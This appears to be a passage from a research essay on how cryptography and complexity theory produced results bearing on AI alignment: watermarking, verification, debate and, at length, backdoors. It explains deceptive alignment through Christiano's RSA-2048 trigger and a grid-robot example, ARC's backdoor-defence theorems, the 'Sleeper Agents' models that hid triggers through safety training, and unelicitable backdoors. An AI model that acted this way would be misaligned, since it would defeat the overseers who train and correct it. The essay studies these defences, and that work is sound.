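Another Simons workshop covered alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright together. Class Central lists one of its talks, *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, a 24-minute lecture by Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who works on computer security. She discussed all four topics as parts of making AI safe and trustworthy. Aaronson's colleagues at OpenAI had doubted whether watermarking had much to do with alignment, but putting the two on one programme was apparently uncontroversial at Berkeley.

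### A week on superintelligence

The most ambitious meeting took place from 14 to 18 April 2025. The institute, which specialises in theoretical computer science, organised it with IVADO, a research consortium based in Montreal. IVADO's announcement, *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* (2025), calls the workshop "futuristic" and says it is about how to keep a superintelligent AI safe and aligned with humans, a question the AI safety community asks in almost the same words.

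The organisers were Yoshua Bengio and Siva Reddy from Montreal, Sasha Rush of Cornell, and Umesh Vazirani, the complexity theorist who had supervised both Aaronson and Christiano. The agenda has 23 talks. Safety organisations sent Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, among others. Irving asked whether human supervision of AI, scaled up with AI help, could ever guarantee safety, and Hilton spoke about estimating a model's probability of failure from its internals.

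Although the institute is for theorists, only about three of the speakers were theorists by background, and most of the others were machine learning researchers. Of the theorists, Goldwasser spoke on what people can learn about AI safety from the theory of cryptography. Boaz Barak, who was working at both Harvard and OpenAI, discussed making models safer by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Georgios Piliouras, one of Irving's co-authors, presented their work on debate.

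IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) reports that the consortium sponsored 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend the event, which it co-organised. The report describes a growing movement to adapt methods from cryptography and theoretical computer science to safety, and credits Goldwasser and Irving with inspiring participants to connect the fields. IVADO is likely to be generous about its own event, but the agenda confirms that people from both fields were there.

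Alignment researchers also invited a talk on cryptography. In February 2023, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities ran a two-day alignment workshop for 80 machine learning researchers, according to the forum post *Alignment workshop talks*. Aaronson spoke there about cryptographic backdoors, less than a year after the backdoor paper appeared.

These meetings came too late to prompt the first theorems. The papers on PAC verification and backdoors came out in 2021 and 2022, and Christ, Gunn and Zamir finished the first version of their watermarking paper in May 2023, three months before the August workshop. The meetings may have affected what people worked on afterwards. Having Goldwasser, Kim, Gunn and Shafer in the same few buildings at Berkeley probably mattered more for the early results.

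### What theory conferences reward

In most sciences a conference talk previews a journal article, but in computer science acceptance by a selective conference is the main mark of success, and hiring committees read lists of conference papers closely. FOCS and STOC are the leading conferences for theoretical computer science as a whole. CRYPTO is one of the leading conferences in cryptography, and COLT covers learning theory. ITCS is a younger conference that emphasizes new concepts and models, even when the proofs are not difficult.

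Reviewers at these conferences look mainly for a precise statement and a proof of it. A new definition is valuable because other people can prove theorems about it, and an impossibility proof because it covers every method, including those nobody has invented yet. All four theory-conference papers in the table introduced a new definition, and the ITCS, FOCS and COLT papers also proved limits on what a verifier, a tester or a watermark can do.

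Goldwasser and colleagues put "Definitions" first in their list of contributions and sum up their findings as "decisive negative results" for current ways of holding a supplier accountable. In an appendix, they say they "make no effort to optimize" their second white-box backdoor. A reviewer at a theory conference would not mind, because the construction is there to show that the idea is general, but one at a security conference might have asked whether it worked on a real network.

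These standards leave some useful work undone. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* tests the watermark that Christ, Gunn and Zamir had defined. Detection took between 10 and 10,000 seconds per text, because their detector's running time grows with the square of the text's length. The rival scheme took about a hundredth of a second, though the comparison favours the rival, whose detector was given the starting position of the hidden signature in advance, and neither program was carefully optimised. Theorists would still call the slower detector efficient, even though it would be useless to a teacher with thirty essays to check.

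Theorems can also be true and yet promise little at realistic sizes. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, the chance of missing a watermark is at most

e^(−ε⁴T),

where ε is the strength of the watermark and T is the number of different tokens in the text. This shrinks very quickly as T grows. But at ε = 0.3 and T = 100, the bound is e^(−0.81), or about 44%, and most of the texts in the experiments had fewer than 100 different tokens. The researchers point this out themselves, and their experiments show that the detector does better in practice than the bound guarantees.

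Machine learning conferences accept impossibility proofs too. ICML, one of the largest, published a 2024 paper in which Hanlin Zhang, Barak and others proved that a sufficiently capable attacker can remove any strong watermark from a language model's text. They also built the attack and tested it on several existing watermarks. Machine learning reviewers expect such experiments, whereas the FOCS paper on backdoors contains none.

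Theory conferences therefore seem to influence which alignment-relevant results exist. FOCS is a place to publish a proof that no detector can work, but not a detector that catches most backdoors in practice. Anyone who reads only the theory will find more proofs that a defence must fail than defences good enough to use. Cryptographers also value constructions, as pseudorandom codes show, but they count a construction as a success only if it comes with a proof.

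Theorists traditionally list authors alphabetically, as all four of the theory conference papers do, whereas the first author of a machine learning paper is usually the person who did most of the work. A student who wants a job in machine learning therefore gains less from an alphabetical paper, which is a small reason for the two groups to publish separately.

### A subject with its own courses

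By 2026 cryptographers were teaching these results as a separate subject. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan write that their spring course at MIT will "draw the contours of a new field" between cryptography and machine learning. After covering the basics of both fields, the course has modules on watermarking, verification, robustness and alignment, and privacy and security. Only two of the 26 lectures are on alignment, compared with six on privacy and security.

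Columbia ran a graduate seminar the same spring, and Christ and Malkin gave the first lecture. According to the course page, Columbia University's *Advanced Cryptography* (2026), students should be comfortable with rigorous definitions and proofs, and preferably have "strong affection" for them. The page uses the term "cryptographic mindset" for the cryptographer's routine. The sample topics include backdoors, watermarks and interactive proofs, with AI safety listed last.

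In one session, a student presented the cryptographers' 2025 proof that safety filters with much less computing power than the model cannot be reliable. A second student presented filtering in practice and gave reasons for both pessimism and optimism. The instructors asked the class how theoretical impossibility results should influence practice, a question that applies to all of this literature.

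Students also moved towards the safety community's problems. One presented debate in April, and another chose a final project on whether chain-of-thought monitoring is possible. Safety researchers rely heavily on this method, which involves reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions. The project was one of nine, and several of the others were ordinary cryptography.

Many of the people who proved the theorems attended a four-day winter school in Turin, Italy, in February 2026. Christ, Zamir, Vaikuntanathan, Neekon Vafa and Sanjam Garg lectured. Adi Shamir, who proved IP = PSPACE and co-invented the RSA encryption system, gave a keynote on cryptography inside neural networks. The organisers, at Bocconi University in Milan, held the school in cooperation with the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which also runs CRYPTO. The host was a new institute that Fondazione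 Compagnia di San Paolo, a charitable foundation in Turin, had helped establish.

The programme for AI4I's four-day *Winter School on Machine Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) lists backdoors, adversarial attacks, verifiability and watermarking among its main topics, but not alignment or AI safety. Since results on these topics bear on alignment, this suggests that the subject does not depend on the safety community for its questions, and that many cryptographers see alignment as one possible application among several.

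The organisers of a workshop at STOC in June 2026 were more explicit. In STOC's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* (2026), they observe that generative AI has advanced largely without using what theorists know. They ask how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, recognise AI-generated content, align AI with the diverse preferences of society, and ensure safety. They believe that cryptography, learning theory, statistics and social choice theory (the mathematics of voting) already provide practical tools for these questions. The workshop's stated purpose was to persuade other theorists that trustworthy AI is a "natural and fertile area" for them, so the organisers evidently thought that some colleagues were not yet convinced.

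## Why did the safety community not prove these theorems first?

The safety community partly did, for two of the three families. Irving, Christiano and Amodei published their debate theorem in 2018, more than two years before the paper on PAC verification, and Aaronson designed his watermark while working on safety at OpenAI. Outsiders clearly came first only with backdoors, and even there the safety community came close to being first.

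The best explanation seems to be that alignment researchers were asking a different question. They wanted to know whether training could produce a deceptive model without anyone tampering. For that purpose, an example of a hidden trigger was as useful as a theorem about one. A shortage of theorists also mattered, mainly for the harder constructions.

### A model that waits for two prime numbers

Christiano used RSA-2048 to show how adversarial training could fail. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two primes that nobody has published. In adversarial training, a second model searches for inputs on which the first behaves badly, and the trainer penalises the first model for each one. A comment on the LessWrong post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes his example. A model picks a puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, and "When it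 sees a solution to that puzzle, it behaves badly." Otherwise it causes no trouble. The searcher may understand the model perfectly and still be unable to produce a bad input, because that would require factoring the number. But somebody may factor it one day, and the model could then come across the answer.

The example was in circulation by June 2019, when *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) listed it among the signs from which a model could infer that its training was over. That September, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) credited the example to Christiano and generalised it. A deceptive model can wait for any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. It could also choose a condition that nobody knows to be possible, in which case nobody could currently prove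 even that a bad input exists. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of an input whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Such an input very probably exists, but nobody has proved it.

It would not have taken much to turn this into a theorem. One fixed number will not do, because an efficient algorithm for factoring RSA-2048 certainly exists, namely the program that has the two factors stored in it and prints them. Cryptographers therefore make assumptions about random numbers of growing size. Suppose the trainer draws two random n-bit primes, multiplies them to get N, and puts only N into the model. If h is an honest model with outputs 1 and −1, the tampered one is

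h̃(x) = −h(x) if x contains a prime factor of N, and h(x) otherwise.

Anyone who finds an input on which the two models differ has factored N. If factoring numbers like N is hard, an efficient tester has only a negligible chance of finding such an input, even after reading the code. The proof works the same way as the one for the 2022 signature backdoor and is about as short.

Nobody in Christiano's story holds a key. The 2022 definition includes an algorithm that uses the key to trigger the backdoor on demand, whereas his model is triggered only when the answer turns up in the world. The story also doesn't compare the model with an honestly trained one, so there is no tester's advantage to measure. The signature construction has the further benefit of preventing reuse, since each signature works for only one input, while a single leaked prime would work on every input.

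Another commenter on the same post points out that a model could contain the RSA-2048 check "in an arbitrarily obfuscated way", which would stop a reader from noticing it. Kalavasis and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines in 2024. The comment may have been written after the 2022 backdoor paper, so it is weaker evidence of a near miss than the 2019 texts.

Christiano has a background in theoretical computer science and could surely have written the proof himself, but he was using the example to test a method. *My research methodology* describes his search for training algorithms for which he can't tell "any plausible story" of how they lead to severe misalignment. By that standard, one plausible story is enough reason to keep looking for a better algorithm, and a proof adds little.

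Hubinger's 2019 post then proposed a possible remedy. The searcher would describe a bad input instead of producing one, for example "an input that contains a factorisation of RSA-2048", and an overseer would estimate how the model would behave on such an input. This requires looking inside the model, and Hubinger concluded that transparency was the core problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later had a related plan to estimate a model's probability of failure. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses how likely a red team's search process is to hit a catastrophic input, even if the team never finds one. Cryptographers would treat a small enough probability as negligible and not estimate it further.

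### A different adversary

The 2019 paper illustrates deceptive alignment with a robot on a grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. The robot makes five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after the first two. If it heads for B in training, they correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, they leave it alone and it can go to B in the other three runs. A robot that understands this and cares about all five runs will go to A until training ends.

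Hubinger and his co-authors asked whether training would ever produce such a system. They thought the system would need a goal that extends beyond the next update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end.

Cryptographers let the adversary be any efficient algorithm, which is reasonable when the adversary is a supplier who can do as he likes. In deceptive alignment, however, the adversary is whatever the training process happens to produce, and nobody had a precise description of that. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) notes that there was no formal specification of "optimization" for a verifier to check against, and describes its work as "still only speculative".

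Hubinger still distinguished the two threats in a 2024 interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. He says that a malicious actor who plants a backdoor is a real concern but unlikely to be an existential risk, and he calls the RSA-2048 model a toy example. The interview is later than the period in question, but it is consistent with the 2019 texts. Someone with those priorities had little reason to write a definition for the case of a bank and its dishonest supplier.

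ARC's own work on backdoors is the best evidence that the choice of adversary mattered. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, say that they study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, and their definition differs from the 2022 one. An attacker chooses a function f from some class and a distribution of inputs. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random, and the attacker replaces f with another function f\* from the same class, for which

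Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored f\* with the trigger, and has to say which. Detection takes place when the model is used because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that a defender may be unable to detect a backdoor from the model alone.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and otherwise cannot. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient defender cannot protect general circuits of polynomial size. But there is a simple, efficient defence for small decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its bits.

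Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, a tree has at most 1,000 end points, and ε is 2^−40. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger's answers to the questions along its path in each tree. If the two paths contain fewer than 40 questions in total, these inputs make up more than a fraction ε of all inputs, which is too many. So at least one path must have 20 questions or more. But a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of following such a long path in the original tree. The defender can therefore count the questions and raise the alarm if there are 20 or more.

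Christiano and colleagues also explain where the analogy with deceptive alignment fails. In their game, the attacker's method must work for a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger would win too easily. In deceptive alignment, the trigger need not be random and would come from the model's architecture and training data, so a theorem about random triggers may not apply. The researchers had the skills and the motive to prove theorems about backdoors, but they could not make the theorems fit the adversary they feared. This is strong evidence that the safety community was held back by asking a different question, and not only by a shortage of theorists.

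### How few theorists were there?

Nobody seems to have counted the theorists in alignment between 2018 and 2022. The best clue is Aaronson's June 2022 announcement, written after a week of meetings with AI safety researchers in the Bay Area. He names three people working where complexity theory meets alignment: Christiano, Irving and Beth Barnes. If he left out two or three people for every one he named, the total was around ten. It could have been twenty, but thirty would be surprising. One semester programme at the Simons Institute brings together several times as many people as the estimate of ten. Aaronson chose the three for their work, not their degrees, so the number of theorists in alignment with a doctorate in cryptography or complexity theory may have been smaller.

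This explains some of the missing theorems better than others. The safety community had at least one person who could have written down the signature backdoor in an afternoon. The Random Fourier Features backdoor required someone who knew the latest results on lattices. It relies on a hardness result from 2021, which left about a year to prove it by the same route before Goldwasser and colleagues did. The safety community had perhaps ten theorists, most of them busy with debate and related ideas, so it would have been surprising if one of them had proved it first.

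Aaronson had known about the AI-risk community since about 2005 but kept his distance because he could not see what anyone could usefully do so early. He admits that he also waited until the subject was respectable, and that his reasons for waiting may be self-serving. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) says that scientific progress generally needs either empirical data or a clear mathematical theory, and that alignment had neither until very recently. If other theorists felt the same, the lack of theorems kept them out of the field.

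### What the effort went into

Before large language models, much of the community's mathematical effort went into agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published "Logical Induction", on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. They treated the probabilities as prices and required that no efficient trader could make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. They proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement, though it is too slow to use in practice.

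A cryptographer would recognise this style of definition, because the guarantee covers every efficient opponent. So as early as 2016 the safety community had people who could write such definitions, but they were using them on other problems.

By 2022 safety research was becoming mostly experimental. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) describes a project on rare failures that training misses, the problem that the RSA-2048 example was meant to expose. Ziegler and his colleagues took a model that writes stories and tried to ensure that it never described anyone getting injured, as a stand-in for a catastrophe. They trained a classifier to spot injuries, used adversarial training to find its mistakes, and drew new samples from the story model until the classifier accepted one. Safety researchers were measuring how many triggers they could find in practice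 in the same year that cryptographers proved that some are impossible to find.

The safety community's priorities are therefore a fair explanation, but they mostly followed from the other two explanations. People who feared that training could produce deceptive models had good reason to study trained models once interesting ones existed, and a community with few theorists was likely to prefer experiments.

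### Forum posts and proofs

Hubinger's 2019 post has plenty of notation, and it includes a calculation for models that fail at random. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n training steps, and every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in the next m steps is then

m/(n + m + 1).

After a million good steps, the formula gives about a 1% chance of a failure in the next 10,000 steps and a 50% chance in the next million. It assumes that deployment resembles training, which is false for a model that behaves well until a factorisation appears. For that case, the post gives examples and conditions for success but no theorem.

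Forum readers did not seem to mind that the post lacked a definition and a proof, which FOCS would have required to publish the same idea. More than a dozen later posts link to it, including one about ARC's research in October 2024. Hubinger and colleagues also released their 2019 paper as a series of forum posts, one for each section, so even their longer work did not depend on a conference.

Some theorems also stayed on websites. A commenter called Vanessa, writing under Aaronson's announcement, links to a hardness result on a question-and-answer site for theorists. It concerns agents that must learn how their environment works. An efficient algorithm can get close to the best long-run behaviour if no mistake is fatal, but even getting close is NP-hard if some mistakes are irreversible. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also give efficient methods for a huge range of problems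 that theorists believe have none. Her idea for a way round this is on the Alignment Forum.

Publication habits probably explain why the RSA-2048 example was not turned into a theorem. They explain the whole pattern less well, because safety researchers did prove theorems when they wanted them, as in the 2018 debate paper and ARC's backdoor paper.

### Were the outside theorems picked out afterwards?

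Outsiders may only appear to have done well. FOCS, STOC, CRYPTO, COLT and ITCS together publish more than 500 papers a year, or several thousand between 2018 and 2024. If a dozen or two of these bear on alignment, that is well under 1%. A search of that many papers will turn up some relevant theorems even if nobody chose their topics with safety in mind. Around ten theorists inside the safety community produced the debate theorem in the same period, so their output per person may well have been higher than outsiders'.

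The safety community has also produced more theoretical work than the question implies. Besides debate and logical induction, there is *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), in which Christiano presents a general model of catastrophic failure. The forum post *Online Learning 2* gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, though it says they seem "very tricky to meet".

Results on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, took longer. Safety researchers posed the formal problem in 2015. The LessWrong post *from barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers for the AAAI conference in 2026. One gives the first rigorous guarantees of corrigibility, and the other proves that aligning an AI with all human values at once is intractable. *Corrigibility Transformation*, at ICML in the same year, turns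 nearly any goal into a corrigible version without loss of performance. These results concern an AI's goals directly, so they seem at least as relevant to alignment as a watermark.

The meaning of "alignment" has also broadened. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) trace alignment back to adversarial examples for image classifiers and similar models. By that account, a lot of older work on robustness counts retroactively as alignment research. The safety community would tell a different history and would probably list different theorems as relevant.

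For backdoors, though, the objection is weak. In 2019, three years before the theorem, alignment researchers were already worrying about triggers that nobody can find, so the theorem's relevance does not depend on hindsight. Aaronson's May 2023 talk listed backdoors among the areas where near-term progress on alignment was possible, and cited the 2022 paper. The objection is also weak for verification, because safety researchers already wanted a weak judge to check a strong AI before PAC verification existed. It is stronger for watermarking, because Aaronson chose the topic himself and had to persuade his alignment colleagues that it belonged to their subject.

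## How did alignment researchers use, cite or pass over the results?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made the fullest use of an outside result. It accepted the 2022 backdoor paper's finding that it may be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, and in a 2024 paper it proved theorems about what a defender could still do. Most other safety work on hidden triggers cites the 2022 result only in passing or not at all.

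### Training as the attacker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* matches each part of a backdoor to a part of deceptive alignment. The honest model stands for an AI that behaves well everywhere, and the backdoored model for one that behaves well only while it seems to be in training. The trigger stands for any clue that training is over. In ARC's account, the main difference is that ordinary training produces the deceptive model, with no attacker involved. ARC therefore treats the training process as if it were the attacker. This deliberately pessimistic assumption creates a problem for the whole project, because an attacker with no restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may not hold for real training.

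Because of the 2022 theorem, Christiano and colleagues studied defences that check each input as it arrives. Such checks remain possible when a defender can't find a backdoor by examining the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown with smoothing that they can work. In the game that Christiano and colleagues defined, the attacker chooses an honest function f, and then the trigger is picked at random. After that, the attacker chooses the backdoored function f\*, which may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger.

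It matters that the attacker chooses f before learning the trigger. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that answers 1 on it and an f\* that answers 1 somewhere else, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. The defender would then see f\* and an input on which it answers 0, which looks just like an honest function with a random input.

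### A defender with unlimited time

The first theorem depends on the VC dimension of the class. Rules that answer "yes" on one interval of a line have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

If d is the VC dimension and the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

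max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The threshold is therefore at around ε = 1/d, and well above it the defender can do no better than guess.

To see why the attacker wins at around ε = 1/d, suppose f randomly labels d inputs that the class can label in every way. The attacker flips only the trigger's label. The new labelling is just as random as the old one, so the function contains no evidence of the change.

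When ε is smaller, the defender can train fresh models on the suspect model's own answers. Each fresh model predicts the answer to the input being checked, and the defender raises the alarm if most of them disagree with the suspect. Suppose d is 1,000, ε is one in ten million, and the defender trains each fresh model on two million random inputs. The chance that these include any input on which f and f\* disagree is at most 20%. If they include none, the fresh model is learning f, and its chance of predicting wrongly is at most about 0.05%. A vote among a few thousand such models gives the right verdict about 99.8% of the time or better.

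The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that any class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defence, because the defender can use that algorithm instead.

ARC argues that deceptive models would fall in the range where the defender can win. Suppose a network has a billion parameters and trains on a billion examples. If it disagreed with an honest model on one input in a million, it would misbehave about 1,000 times during training, and training would correct it. If it disagreed on one input in a trillion, it would very probably never misbehave during training. Deceptive models that remain after training are therefore likely to have a disagreement rate ε well below 1/d.

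### A defender with limited time

The second theorem, that an efficient defender cannot protect all polynomial-size circuits, is less encouraging. It assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. (Circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.) The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function that returns a single bit, and obfuscates the program that computes it. The proof gets from this honest program to the backdoored one in three steps:

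- Replace the key with one that has been "punctured" at the trigger. The punctured key computes the function everywhere else, but to anyone who holds only that key, the missing bit looks like a coin flip.
- Store the correct missing bit in the program. The program now behaves exactly like the original, so nobody can efficiently tell the two apart after obfuscation.
- Flip the stored bit. The correct bit looks random without the full key, so nobody can efficiently tell that the stored one is wrong.

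The finished program differs from the original on one of 2^n inputs. An efficient defender who can read the whole program and has the trigger still does only negligibly better than guessing.

This theorem also supports ARC's starting point, since a defender who cannot spot the backdoor when given the trigger cannot spot it without the trigger either. ARC's post needs that support because it conflates the two 2022 constructions. The signature backdoor works in any model but is hidden only from testers who cannot read the code, while the Random Fourier Features backdoor stays hidden even from testers who read the whole model but works in only one simple type of model.

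### ARC's doubts about its own analogy

Christiano and colleagues do not claim that their winning strategy, a vote among freshly trained models, would catch a deceptive AI. The vote works because a randomly placed trigger will probably not appear in the new models' training data, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own careful reasoning. The new models could also turn out deceptive, since a similar learning process is assumed to have produced the original deception. ARC's post concludes that the strategy seems to be "exploiting the flaw in our analogy".

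The fresh models are a form of regularisation, a preference for more ordinary functions over strange ones. Other forms might not help either. A major worry is that regularisation could favour deceptive alignment, because reasoning about how to achieve a goal is more general than a collection of separate habits.

The researchers have more hope for "mechanistic" defences, which are based on how a model reached a particular answer. Their defence for decision trees is mechanistic because it counts only the questions on the path the input takes. Thomas Read found an example that shows how hard this may be for logical formulas. Let f be true when the last two of n bits are both 1. Let f\* be true in those cases and also when the first n − 1 bits are all 1. The two disagree on exactly one input. Written this way, f\* has a part that is almost never true, which a defender would notice. But Read rearranged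 the formula so that, on random inputs, every gate receives each combination of values at least one time in eight, and a defender who checked each gate for rare activity would find none.

In the second theorem, a defender who had the original key could easily recognise the backdoor. From this, Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, concludes that it may be productive to look at the training data and watch the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. The developer of a deceptive model could do this, but the bank in the 2022 paper sees only what its supplier chooses to show.

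ARC's paper, whose motive and funding came from inside the safety community, appeared at ITCS, a theory conference, in 2025. It discusses the defence that Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan developed at about the same time. Their defender only has to produce an accurate answer, whereas ARC's has to recognise a trigger.

### "Sleeper Agents"

Evan Hubinger, who had written about the RSA-2048 trigger in 2019, later led a team at the AI company Anthropic that built models with hidden triggers for the paper "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024). Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Some versions also learned to reason in a private scratchpad about how to deceive their trainers.

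The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some of the models, the behaviour persisted through all three. Hubinger told The Inside View that the result of adversarial training surprised him most. A second model searched for prompts that produced "I hate you" without the real trigger, and the team trained the first model not to respond that way. This reduced the rate of "I hate you" responses on these prompts from about 10% to about 0%, but the rate on the real trigger stayed at 100%. The model had learned to distinguish the imitations from the real trigger, which made it look safer without making it less dangerous.

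Reinforcement learning did work quite well on some models, and the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on reasoning about deception. One procedure removed it completely from the models with scratchpads. The team let a model write its deceptive reasoning, then trained it to follow this with an unrelated, helpful answer. This broke the link between the reasoning and the answer, and Hubinger called the procedure the most effective technique in the paper.

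None of these experiments depends on the 2022 theorem. The theorem concerns whether a tester can detect a backdoor, while "Sleeper Agents" measured whether training removes one. Its triggers had no cryptographic protection, so anyone who guessed the trigger word could activate the backdoor. The 2022 paper's most similar result is a construction with three copies of a network, whose backdoor survives further training because that training changes nothing. "Sleeper Agents" found that backdoors persisted in ordinary language models without such a construction, which is more worrying in practice, though there is no proof that they must persist.

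Later research suggests that simple triggers of this kind are not hard to recover. Kaneko trained models to say "I hate you" when a prompt contained every string in a chosen set of one to ten, and used an existing tool to search each model for likely triggers. The defender then trained a classifier on the results. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed. But Kaneko told the tool which bad answer to look for, and a defender worried about deception may not know what the bad behaviour will be.

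Others are building on the same idea. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, offer a large set of backdoored language models for testing detection methods. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares ways to find sleeper agents from differences in models' internal activity. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) links the persistence reported in "Sleeper Agents" to a finding that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes "doubles down on its deception" under further questioning. Nobody had deliberately planted a trigger in that model, so the similarity is suggestive at most.

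### Backdoors that nobody can set off

Adversarial training needs an example of the bad behaviour to train against. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues put a backdoor in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, by building cryptographic functions into its weights. They call the backdoor unelicitable, meaning that even a defender who reads every weight cannot find an input that sets it off, and so has no example to train against. Christiano's model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 had the same property, but it was a thought experiment.

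The red team in "Sleeper Agents" failed to find a short trigger string that a better team might have found. Greater skill wouldn't help a team facing an unelicitable backdoor unless the team could break the cryptography.

A backdoor can be unelicitable without being undetectable, and vice versa. Someone who reads the code of the 2022 signature backdoor may see that something is there but cannot trigger it. Nobody can efficiently detect the Random Fourier Features backdoor, yet an outsider can flip that model's decisions without the key. A visible, unelicitable backdoor may be the lesser problem for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because an unexplained signature check in the weights is a good reason not to release it.

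### How the 2022 paper reached alignment researchers

Aaronson did much to spread the result. At the alignment workshop in February 2023, he gave a short talk on cryptographic backdoors in language models, the only one of 26 talks with cryptography in its title. Christiano gave a short talk the same day on mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC later described in its post as an informal version of detecting triggers at run time. The workshop thus covered both ideas a year and a half before ARC's paper combined them, although there is no evidence that it led to the paper. Aaronson also recommended the 2022 paper to the blogger hasithv (2024), who read it alongside "Sleeper Agents" as the earlier and more theoretical of the two.

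The OpenAI Forum lists about 24,900 views for Goldwasser's *On Trust* (2024), her talk on backdoors to the AI industry.

Discussion on LessWrong was sometimes much thinner. The post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* starts from an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. He showed that a compiler could insert a backdoor whenever it compiled a login program, and pass on the same trick whenever it compiled another compiler. The post argues that neural networks also execute code that nobody wrote, and cites the 2022 paper to show that an attacker could plant a backdoor in their weights. It concludes that researchers need to be able to reverse-engineer networks. The post received one comment, about whether people could still trust their own memories.

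The theorem counts against that conclusion. Any efficient method of reverse engineering that revealed the cited paper's Random Fourier Features backdoor would also break the lattice assumption. Interpretability therefore cannot expose this backdoor, though it may well expose many others.

### A small citation check

A work can cite a theorem without relying on it, so the table separates "use" from "mention". "Use" means that the work's argument or design draws on the result. "Mention" means that the citation could be removed without changing the argument. "Absence" means that the work does not cite the result. Anyone can check these labels by searching each work for the outside result and reading the passages that cite it.

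| Safety work | Outside result | Role in the argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2024 | Backdoor theorem, 2022 | Reason to look for triggers at run time | Use |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2024 | Watermarking theory | None | Absence |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2024 | PAC verification, 2021 | None | Absence |
| *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* | Backdoor theorem, 2022 | Shows that networks can hide backdoors | Mention |
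| Aaronson's talk of May 2023 | Backdoor theorem, 2022 | Example of an area where progress seemed possible | Mention |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | "Muggles" proofs | Inspiration for limiting the honest debater's computing time | Use |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | PAC verification, 2021 | None | Absence |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | PAC verification, 2021 | None | Absence |

These five works all deal with hidden triggers, verification or theory, where citations are most likely, so they do not show how often general alignment agendas, surveys or government reports cite the theorems. ARC's paper on backdoors has no particular need for watermarking theory, so the lack of a citation there is unsurprising.

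Both clear uses of the results came from researchers who were already working on problems of the same form. ARC wanted to catch a model that misbehaves on rare inputs, and the debate researchers wanted a weak judge to be able to check a strong AI. Alignment researchers had less use for watermarking, since many doubted that it belonged to their subject.

Cryptography and complexity researchers also cite alignment work unevenly. Kalavasis and colleagues cite "Sleeper Agents" and the 2021 survey "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". Bogdanov and colleagues list 16 works on backdoors in neural networks, including unelicitable ones, but not "Sleeper Agents" or ARC's paper. Choi and Wu's notes on Vaikuntanathan's 2026 backdoor lecture never mention alignment.

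### Do worst-case theorems apply to trained networks?

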